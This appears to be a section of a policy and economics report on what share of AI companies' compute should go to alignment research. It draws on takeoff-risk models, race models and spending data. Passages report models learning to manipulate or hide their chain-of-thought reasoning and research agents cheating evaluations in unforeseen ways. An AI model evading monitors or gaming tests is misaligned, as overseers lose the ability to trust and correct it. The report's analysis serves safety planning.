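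Nobody at these companies appears to have said publicly that alignment research is already going as fast as it can. The phrase "maximum speed" in Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) refers to scaling capabilities. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling its models at that speed for much longer, and that alignment needs much more progress.

### Would a constant share be enough?

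If a company's total compute doubles every six months, 5 percent of it will be four times as much in a year, and the AI agents running on it will be better researchers. Alignment gets harder as models get stronger, but perhaps these gains will be enough that alignment's share of compute never needs to rise.

Shah makes the most persuasive case that a partial allocation could do as well. He thinks alignment researchers can make progress by studying what goes wrong with today's models, forecasting what will go wrong over the next year or so, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning. Because this work closely resembles capability research, an AI that can speed up one should be able to speed up the other, as long as the company is willing to allocate compute to alignment. Alignment might even gain more, because capability research depends on enormous training runs that extra AI labour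 does little to shorten.

Capability research gains from the same improvements, which weakens the argument. Suppose a company uses 5 percent of its compute for alignment research and 50 percent for capability research, and better agents make both ten times as fast. The company does ten times as much alignment research in a month, but it also reaches each new level of capability in a tenth of the time. By the time it builds a dangerous model, it has done as much alignment research as it would have without the better agents. A constant share is enough only if the present ratio is enough and each new level of capability needs no more alignment work than the last.

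Agents may also help alignment less than they help capability research. Under Greenblatt's formula, which has an exponent of 0.6, making AI research 15 times as fast makes safety research only about five times as fast. The example company would then do about a third as much safety work for each step in capability. If research speed were proportional to compute, the company would have to raise safety's share from 5 to 15 percent to do as much safety work per step as before, which would take its entire pool. With the diminishing returns in Gan's learning curve, no share would be enough, because the company would need to learn 2.95 times as fast and the curve reaches only 2.74 times even at 100 percent.

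Shah would dispute the 0.6. He agrees that alignment and capability research differ a good deal today, but expects the differences to be fairly small by the time AI can automate either. Much of the disagreement over constant shares is about whether he is right. Anthropic is less hopeful, at least about present models. It chose the nine-agent problem because a single number could measure success, and says most alignment problems are much messier. Pachocki likewise observes that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than abilities that aren't. Unless that changes, agents will probably keep helping capability research more, and alignment's share will have to rise to compensate.

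Gan builds a version of the constant-share argument into the model. The company's learning speed depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so at a steady 5 percent it learns no faster after 18 months, even though its safety researchers then have eight times as many chips. One way to read this is that the problem gets harder about as fast as compute grows.

Even with enough labour, alignment could become a different kind of problem as AI becomes superhuman. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks companies' alignment plans might work, but that there isn't compelling evidence they will survive the move from human-level to superhuman AI. A partial allocation that works at first may stop working once people can no longer read and judge what models do.

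OpenAI's experience so far doesn't settle whether a partial allocation would do as well. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, but warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. He also expects limited confidence in monitoring to slow AI progress more and more. If he is right, giving safety a small, constant share of effort will also slow capability research at a company that scales only as fast as it can safely monitor its models.

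### Should alignment wait for stronger models?

The last argument for holding back is that a company might do better to put little into alignment now and much more once stronger models can do most of the research. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, in which a company saves most of its lead for a pause near the handoff, relies partly on this argument.

There is a good case for a partial allocation, because a company that did all its alignment research early would miss discoveries that depend on later progress in AI. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training any time soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He also points out that some of the most useful safety methods came out of general progress. One is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out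 before it acts. This became possible only after companies trained models to reason that way. In the nine-agent study, ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models and might have worked on more capable ones.

Early work can also turn out to be a mistake. Shah recalls that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment papers and discussions to training text to make the models better alignment researchers. The prevailing opinion is now nearly the opposite, and developers would rather remove such text because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or reveal which safeguards to expect. A company that had committed to the first plan would now be undoing it. Shah accepts that some preparation for automated alignment research is possible, but thinks it is mostly more efficient to work on other things and adapt when the agents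 arrive.

However, a company can't save unused compute for later. If the example company left its 10 points in capability research instead of giving them to safety now, it would get stronger models about two months sooner but give up a year of safety work with three times the compute. Those models would have to be far better research agents than their predecessors to make up for the lost work, and nothing would oblige the company to use them for alignment.

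A new model that makes alignment research three times as fast probably makes capability research at least three times as fast too, which shortens the time before the next model. Waiting for stronger models therefore helps only if the company then holds back capability research while its agents work on alignment, as Greenblatt and Larsen propose. Otherwise, the extra productivity goes into both kinds of research, and the company ends up with the constant share again.

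General progress can also make alignment research harder. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, although better models made it possible. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of pressure to look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Researchers who wait for better tools may therefore lose some they already have, such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

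Designing evaluations is the most urgent work, because later agents will need them from the start. The nine agents found ways to cheat that nobody had predicted, even though the researchers had worked hard to prevent cheating. Much stronger agents would find more, and a company that gave them most of its compute before it had reliable tests would get high scores without knowing whether its models were any safer. Developing these tests takes people and compute now, though perhaps not all that could be redirected. The rest could go to large experiments on current models, provided the company has enough people to run them and judge the results.

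## Should the compute come from customers or from capability research?

The example company can take its ten points of compute from customers or from capability research. If it takes them from customers, new models still arrive on schedule, but people get less use out of existing ones. If it takes them from capability research, customers keep their share, but new models arrive later. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also postpones whatever good the finished system would do. Gan compares the two options by how much each reduces risk for a given loss to customers.

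### The scenario and its two limits

Gan models a takeoff that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company keeps Gan's starting split of compute, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The assumed chance that people permanently lose control of AI before the takeoff ends is 75 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" when it proposed rules for US developers.

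A regulator moves compute into safety to make that chance as small as possible, within two limits. The first, a service budget, caps customers' losses. Gan scores services with an index that rises with the quality of the model and with the square root of the compute customers get, so each chip they give up hurts them more than the one before. In the main case, they may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The second limit is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This limit represents a rival that would overtake a slower company.

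Slowing capability research also uses up the service budget, because it delays better models for customers. Gan can therefore measure the effect of taking compute from either source in the same unit.

### Progress, knowledge and hazard

Let x, s and i be the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers, so that x + s + i = 1. Capability, F, climbs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end:

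progress per month = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the company's total compute. φ(F) is how much a given amount of research compute achieves when the company's best model has capability F. φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Because of the square root, a company that halves x still progresses at 71 percent of its old pace.

Growing compute makes the delay smaller again. Because √K doubles every 12 months, a full-speed company has done 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research (in units that suit the formula) by the time it finishes. A company with half the share works through those units 1/√2 as fast, so it finishes in month t, where

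(2^(t/12) − 1) / √2 = 1.83

The slowed company finishes in month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed company does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

Safety research meanwhile adds 0.0861 × y(s) a month to the stock of knowledge, S, where y(s) is the learning curve from the previous section. Knowledge lowers the monthly hazard:

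hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × progress per month] × e^(−S)

Gan calls the first term in the brackets state risk. It builds up every month that models of capability F are in use, because they have more chances to escape control. The second term is step risk, the danger of training a stronger model, which is the same whether the company takes a week or a year to train it. At full speed, each accounts for half of the danger. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the increase in capability.

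If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39, and halving H would lower the chance to 50 percent.

### What one more point of safety compute costs

When customers supply the compute, they lose a fraction 1 − √(i / 0.45) of their services, where i is their remaining share of compute. The 11.5 percent cap on lost services therefore lets the regulator cut their share from 45 to 35.2 percent and raise safety's from 5 to 14.8 percent. This is close to the example company's ten-point move, but here the cap determines the size of the move, and the company could reassign much more.

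Suppose the regulator now wants one more point for safety. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or just over three days, and cuts the total hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, which causes no delay. Safety researchers get the same extra chips either way, but the delay gives them more time to learn before each level of capability arrives. The company also spends longer at each level, which adds state risk, but at this point the benefit of the extra learning is more than five times the harm from the extra exposure.

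How much customers lose from the delay depends on how much more compute they can use when the takeoff period ends. The company then no longer needs its capability research, which frees about half of its compute. If customers can use all of that at once, their share jumps to 95 percent, and they lose a great deal with each day of delay. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the company built the hardware for training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose only some improvement in quality.

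| Where the extra point comes from | Takeoff-period services lost | Cut in total hazard | Hazard cut per 1 percent of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 2.11% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 1.18% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Customers are the cheaper source in the first case and capability research in the second.

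### The 63.5 percent threshold

Somewhere between those cases, the two sources are equally good. Gan finds that point by calculating how much finishing improves customers' services. If customers' share goes from 35.2 percent just before the end to 95 percent just after, services improve by √(95/35.2) − 1, or 64 percent. If their share only returns to 45 percent, services improve by 13 percent. The two sources are equally good when services improve by 34.3 percent, which corresponds to a customer share of 35.2 × 1.343² = 63.5 percent just after the end.

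If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute after the takeoff period, the extra safety compute should come from them. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well. Changing the assumptions moves this threshold a long way:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
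| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Progress is proportional to research compute | 41.1% |
| Nine tenths of present safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Services rise with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |
| Services rise with the three-quarters power of compute | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their services | 106.5% |
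| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

Safety keeps 5 percent of compute in the baseline, so customers can never have more than 95 percent. Any threshold above 95 percent therefore means that capability research is the better source, whatever happens afterwards. A large research share favors taking compute from research because losing one point out of 65 slows progress less than losing one out of 50. If progress were proportional to research compute, each lost point would delay progress more, and customers would usually be the better source.

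When most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, researchers gain much more from extra time than from extra chips, which favours slowing capability research. If safety research is very unproductive, even extra time helps little, and the threshold falls.

The threshold is most sensitive to how quickly the value of extra compute to customers diminishes. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of compute, which is convenient for the algebra but wasn't estimated from data. This corresponds to a price elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1 percent price cut would raise the use of AI by about 2 percent. Short-run estimates for language models are only just above 1. Taken at face value, they imply that customers already have most of the value they can get and would lose a great deal if their compute shrank sharply. The threshold would then be so high that capability research should always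 contribute compute. Customers may adapt more in the long run, as firms redesign their work around cheap AI, so the short-run estimates probably overstate how quickly the value diminishes. Even so, they suggest that the square-root baseline favors taking compute from customers.

A larger service budget favours cutting capability research for a related reason. As the regulator takes more compute from customers, each further percentage point hurts them more, while the harm from delaying the finished system doesn't rise in the same way. Once the budget lets customers lose 30.2 percent of their services, which leaves them 22 percent of the compute, taking compute from capability research does less harm even if they could use all the freed chips.

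Delay causes a greater loss when customers absorb the freed compute slowly. If they need 6 to 24 months after the work ends to absorb it, finishing raises the value of their services by 73 to 116 percent, compared with 64 percent if they absorb it immediately. The company's compute keeps growing, so a month's delay postpones a series of later, larger increases.

### Anthropic's spending and the threshold

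Anthropic's accounts offer a test, because they show how much of its compute serves paying customers. Tom's Hardware divides the spending for the first half of each year as follows:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
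| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

In Gan's model, once capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, it is the cheaper source of extra safety compute, however much customers could use later. At least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers in 2025, just short of that threshold, and at least 73 percent did in the first half of 2026. Spending on paying customers more than doubled in a year, while spending on everything else grew fivefold. Gan concludes from these accounts that Anthropic should find extra safety compute by slowing capability research.

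The 73 percent includes more than capability research. Free access makes up 7 points of it and safety research perhaps 4. Without those, capability research and internal use together come to about 62 percent, slightly below the flip point. Gan accepts that the true share could be that low.

The conclusion mostly holds after the correction. With a research share of 62 percent, the threshold would still be near 90 percent, so taking compute from customers would sacrifice less value than taking it from research only if customers could take over nearly all the company's compute as soon as the takeoff period ended. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, which makes a quick takeover plausible. But Gan infers from the same excess demand that a company that keeps chips in research while paying customers wait must value those chips above the revenue they would bring. Part of that value comes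 from staying ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value capability research less than the company does, and would cut it before rationing customers any further.

These accounts may already be out of date. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute between July and September, nearly as much as the $5.56 billion it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the previous quarter. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its contracted capacity, so customers' share of the spending may well have risen since June. Short-term compute also costs much more per chip, so shares of spending are now a poorer guide to shares of compute.

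Other companies fall on both sides of the point where the answer flips. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. At half, the answer again depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

### How far the risk falls

With the 11.5 percent budget, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, taken entirely from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the regulator can vary the share over the takeoff period without customers losing more in total, the chance falls to 51.0 percent. The "varied" plans in this table can change the shares at eleven points as capability rises.

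| Most that customers may lose | Constant, from customers | Varied, from customers | Varied, with capability cuts, if customers can use all freed compute | Varied, with capability cuts, if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

In the first row, a regulator with a small budget could leave capability research alone and lose almost nothing. Also cutting capability research lowers the risk by at most 0.91 percentage points, and by only 0.002 points if customers could use all the freed compute. Choosing when to spend lowers the risk by seven times the larger of those two amounts.

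At the budget in the bottom row, by contrast, a constant plan leaves customers with 4.3 percent of the company's compute. Varying the safety share over time hardly helps, because customers have little compute left to give up at any date. Cutting capability research then lowers the risk by a further 8.9 points, or by 15.5 points if customers couldn't use the freed compute. None of these plans delays a level of capability by more than 5.1 months, well inside the 12-month limit.

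The risk keeps falling all the way down the table, so the model doesn't support the claim that safety compute beyond the first row would be useless. It also doesn't show which row the regulator should choose, because Gan takes the service budget as given and never asks how much risk reduction would justify a particular loss to customers. The regulator would have to answer that question to decide between moving part of the compute and moving as much as possible.

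### Why spending early wins

A simple plan captures most of the gain from timing. It starts with 25.8 percent of compute in safety, taking all the extra from customers, and returns to 5 percent once capability has made 30 percent of its total increase. This lowers the risk to 52.1 percent. The best plan with many changes lowers it to 51.0 percent, but starts with more than a third of compute in safety.

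The "early" period takes up most of the calendar time here. Gan's formula for the full-speed dates implies that capability takes about 12 months to cover the first 30 percent of the climb and 15 months to cover the first half. The second half, which carries three quarters of the danger, takes only three months. Under the simple plan, heavy spending on safety therefore lasts a year and ends before most of the danger begins.

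What researchers learn in the first month lowers the hazard in every later month, while what they learn in the last month protects almost nothing. Early compute is also cheap for customers. The company has an eighth as much compute at the start as after 18 months, and its models are a tenth as good, so a given share of it provides far fewer services. Gan combines these effects in a formula for the ratio of safety compute to customer compute:

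monthly change in log(s/i) = −2 × hazard / A − G + 2r − μ × progress per month

A is the hazard still to come, G is the growth of compute (0.116 a month), r is the discount rate (0.0025 a month) and μ is the growth in model quality over the whole climb. Only the discounting term favors later spending, and it is very small. Growth in compute, net of discounting, alone makes the best ratio fall by at least 10.5 percent a month whenever the regulator is free to adjust both shares.

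Part of this result comes from Gan's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the number of chips. Under that assumption, a given share teaches just as much early on, with an eighth of the hardware, as it does later. If the part of learning that needs compute instead grew with the square root of the number of chips, the growth terms would cancel. The remaining danger and the rising quality of models would still favour using compute for safety early, but less strongly.

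The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, would rather slow capability research late, when the danger is greater and smarter AIs can do more of the alignment research. It objects to holding capability research at a constant low share because most of the extra time then comes while AI is still fairly weak. Gan's regulator does roughly the opposite when it has a budget of 34.5 percent or more, cutting capability research most at the very start. An early cut delays every later level of capability, and the extra exposure comes only at levels where models are not yet very dangerous.

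Whether to wait for AI helpers depends on how much more productive they make safety research. Gan's baseline assumes that this productivity stays constant over the takeoff period. It would have to grow more than 3.16-fold from the start to the end of that period for the best ratio of safety to customer compute to rise at any point. Under Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold speed-up in AI research would make safety research about four times as fast. That is only just above the minimum, and the gain must also outweigh the loss from having less danger left to prevent. On these numbers, the case for starting early is stronger unless AI helps safety research much more than Greenblatt expects.

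### When moving compute to safety raises the hazard

If safety research teaches nobody anything, even with more compute, moving chips to it from customers would leave the risk unchanged. Moving them from capability research would raise the risk if the company's models carry any state risk, because the company would spend longer with each generation and there would be more time for something to go wrong. Gan proves that this holds whatever the other numbers in the mathematical model are.

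A weaker version of the problem matters even if safety research has some value. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as in the baseline, slowing capability research to free compute for more of it would still lower the risk, but by less than taking the same compute from customers. The two have equal effects on risk when productivity is 16.3 percent of the baseline. Nobody has measured productivity in these units, so such a low figure can't be ruled out. The automated experiments described earlier suggest that extra compute does help, at least on well-defined problems.

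The answer also depends on the balance between step risk, the danger from training stronger models, and state risk, the danger from using existing ones. If all the danger were step risk, extra time could never hurt. Incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face are evidence of state risk, since a model already in operation caused the break-in.

A complete pause can work differently from a permanently lower share because chips may keep accumulating during the pause. If they do, the company passes through the dangerous levels faster when it resumes, leaving less time for harm at each one. In Gan's model, an early pause can therefore lower the total hazard even if nobody learns anything during it. This depends on existing models being fairly safe during the pause, and on step risk being no worse when capability jumps quickly.

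### How much depends on one scenario

The percentages above depend on assumed risks, and Gan presents them that way. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe was 40 percent if outside assessors limited each company's monthly risk. Gan treats this arrangement as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded plan at the 11.5 percent budget would leave a risk of 58.1 percent instead of 51.0 percent. If the pause lowered it to 30 percent, that plan would leave a risk of 43.2 percent.

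The threshold for choosing between customers and capability research varies much less than the risk figures do. It stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent across all of Gan's alternative assumptions about the hazard. It doesn't depend on the starting risk, because reducing every danger by the same proportion doesn't change which source is better to draw from. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent, for example, the threshold is the same, and the best plan that takes compute from customers lowers the risk to 5.3 percent.

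Gan also considers a regulator who must commit to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works. Unless safety work also speeds up capability, this makes little difference: at the 11.5 percent budget, the chosen shares come within 0.15 points of the best result a regulator who knew could achieve. But even well-chosen shares can do little to reduce the risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the dangers are unchanged, a safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the full-speed risk only from 97.9 percent to 96.8 percent.

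The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI dominates human experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control at that point can help align its successors. Alignment researchers who worry most about what happens beyond human-level AI will find this the hardest assumption to accept. If the final level of state risk instead continued after the takeoff period and faded only as knowledge grew, the same 14.5 percent share would leave a 99.3 percent chance of catastrophe. The choice of source would barely be affected, since the threshold would rise only to 65.8 percent.

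The model contains one regulated company. It represents the company's rival only as the 12-month deadline, which never changes in response to what the company does. The company has no aims of its own and no reason to cheat. "Services" are measured as an index, not as revenue, so Gan can't say whether the company could afford to lose them.

### Why the model does not test a full allocation

Gan limits safety to 70 percent of compute and requires the company to keep at least 2 percent in capability research and 1 percent with customers. The company must also reach the end of the takeoff period within 12 months of the full-speed date. Under the formula for progress, a company with a constant capability share below about 8 percent would miss that deadline, and one that stopped capability research for good would never finish. The model therefore compares only partial allocations and excludes the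 option of putting all research effort into alignment until the problem is solved, however long that takes.

The deadline would also exclude some proposals that fall well short of a full allocation. The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability. In Gan's model, that split would cause a delay of about 15 months, too long to meet the deadline. If the safety work also advanced capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the delay would be about 10 months, which would meet the deadline.

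The excluded options might do well. Gan sets the productivity of safety research using a year-long pause that lowers the risk to 40 percent with safety at its usual 5 percent share. That is lower than any plan achieves at the 11.5 percent budget, although the 40 percent is an input to the model, not a finding. A company that paused and also gave the idle research compute to safety should do better still, since its safety researchers would have the same extra year and about eleven times the compute.

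## How do rivals and the cost of delay change the right share?

Gan represents the rival as a fixed deadline, but a real competitor watches the leader and decides how fast to go. This gives every developer a dilemma. If it moves resources from capability research to alignment, its own models will probably be safer, but a less careful company may be the first to build something dangerous. If it doesn't, it stays ahead with models it has done less to make safe.

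The dilemma is much milder when the resources are taken from serving customers, because the developer loses income but little speed. Taking the example company's 10 points from capability research instead would delay it by two months. That would hardly matter if the company had a year's lead, but it would drop to second place if it were only six weeks ahead.

### A race in which safety costs speed

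*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the dilemma. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

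The winning team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A losing team gets 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it was already going to win 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

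s = μ / (e × n)

If the right side is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Five teams on fairly good terms are more dangerous than two bitter rivals. The chance of disaster also rises if every team can see every other team's capability, from 50 to 67 percent for two bitter rivals and from 80 to 83 percent for five. However, a later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the effect of openness depends on how close the race is, because teams compete less when they discover they are far apart but may cut corners to win when they discover they are close.

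### When one developer's caution lowers the total risk

The same model can show what happens if one of two bitter rivals (μ still at 1) becomes more careful and the other doesn't react. The table compares a fairly careful rival, with safety at 0.5, and a reckless one, at 0.2.

| Cautious team's safety | Its chance of winning (rival at 0.5) | Total chance of disaster (rival at 0.5) | Its chance of winning (rival at 0.2) | Total chance of disaster (rival at 0.2) |
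|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50.0% | 25% | 72.7% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 46.0% | 18% | 72.8% |
| 0.83 | 22% | 42.6% | 7% | 75.7% |
| 1 | 13% | 43.8% | 2% | 78.4% |

Against the fairly careful rival, extra caution lowers the total risk until the cautious team reaches 0.83. After that, the team loses so often that further precautions rarely matter. Against the reckless rival, the total risk is lowest at about 0.53, and a team that aims for complete safety makes a disaster more likely. In both cases, a team that wants to minimize the total risk should be more careful than its rival, but only by a third of a point.

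Partial caution is best against a rival that ignores it, but complete caution can be far better if the rival responds. Suppose the first team commits to complete safety and the second believes it. The second team's best safety level then rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to cut so many corners to win. The total chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent, and the first team still wins a third of the time.

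*Against racing to AGI* describes the same mechanism in reverse, where a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Anyone who assumes that a rival will go at full speed regardless therefore overestimates the benefit of racing.

A unilateral shift can also work even if rivals don't respond. A leader far enough ahead can become safer and still win, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calculates that a government could create such a leader by subsidising one developer's compute heavily enough. A leader can also publish alignment methods that its rivals would use. However, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, because selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. A company that had been holding back might use the new methods to launch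 sooner.

Moving resources out of capability research mostly changes who leads if the race is close and the rival is reckless, doesn't notice the shift, and doesn't use the alignment results.

### Why firms race even when they expect to lose by it

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a choice closer to this report's question. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

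Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that players race however large the shared catastrophe is. If dropping out doesn't change a firm's exposure to the catastrophe, a larger catastrophe gives it no more reason to drop out.

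Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than that critical number, some of the extra resources may go into safety and lower the risk, but if there are more, the extra resources raise it. A regulator that limited every firm's compute could therefore do harm in an industry with few firms, and a company with many rivals may struggle to keep the effort it meant for alignment from going to other work.

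Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also find, consistent with the two-team arithmetic, that a firm can gain by credibly committing to more safety, because its competitors should then slow down. A cautious public project could have the same effect. Executives who warn about AI while building it as fast as they can are not necessarily hypocrites, because competition pushes each of them to hurry, and a rule that bound everyone would relieve that pressure.

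### When two firms can pace each other

The firms in that model choose their split once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

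What the firms do depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the real, changing rate:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but no longer a race at full speed whatever happens |

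With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the hazard is 0.9, which is between them, so either outcome is possible. If the firms start level, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each and racing together only 0.345. If one firm is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets a short safe period, loses its lead and then has to race anyway. This is worth 0.340 to it, slightly less than if it had never slowed. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing first.

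More danger makes cooperation easier here because a firm restrains itself only to protect its own profits. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would restrain themselves at lower levels of danger.

Faster alignment research also helps, because it raises g, which lowers both limits. Suppose the hazard were a constant 0.4 whenever capability was above the threshold. With g at 0.5, the firms could only race. Raising g to 0.75 would lower the limits to 0.25 and 0.5 and make pacing possible. Moving resources to alignment might therefore make an agreement more stable even before it made any model safer. But Fudenberg and Koh take g as given, so they don't ask who would pay to raise it. Because the firms share the threshold, each would benefit from the other's alignment research and so have a reason to let the other do it.

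Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that works at full speed in secret for six months while its rival keeps to half speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps that lead after the rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing can fail if firms take too long to learn about each other's internal models. Outside evaluators who could report on those models would shorten the delay.

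In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that all the danger comes from developing AI and none from using it, so firms that stop are safe. A firm continues as long as another step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. If a month's development would add 4 percent to profits at a 3 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the gain falls to 3 percent, it is willing to stop if its rival does too. Firms that can see each other perfectly and know each other to be rational always stop by that point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

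The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops, both race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first.

### Jones's calculation of what society should spend

A company that pays for alignment research bears the whole cost, but nearly everyone it protects is outside the company. The right amount for society may therefore be far larger than any firm would choose. The economist Charles Jones estimates that amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) by treating AI like any other threat to life. For example, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

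Let s be the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk. The best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, the right side comes to 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

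For a fuller answer, Jones has to say how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. After allowing for the ten years that people will have used up by then, and for discounting at about 1 percent a year, V falls from 180 to about 122. The best share then solves

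e^(6.93 s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

which gives 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. This would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
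| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

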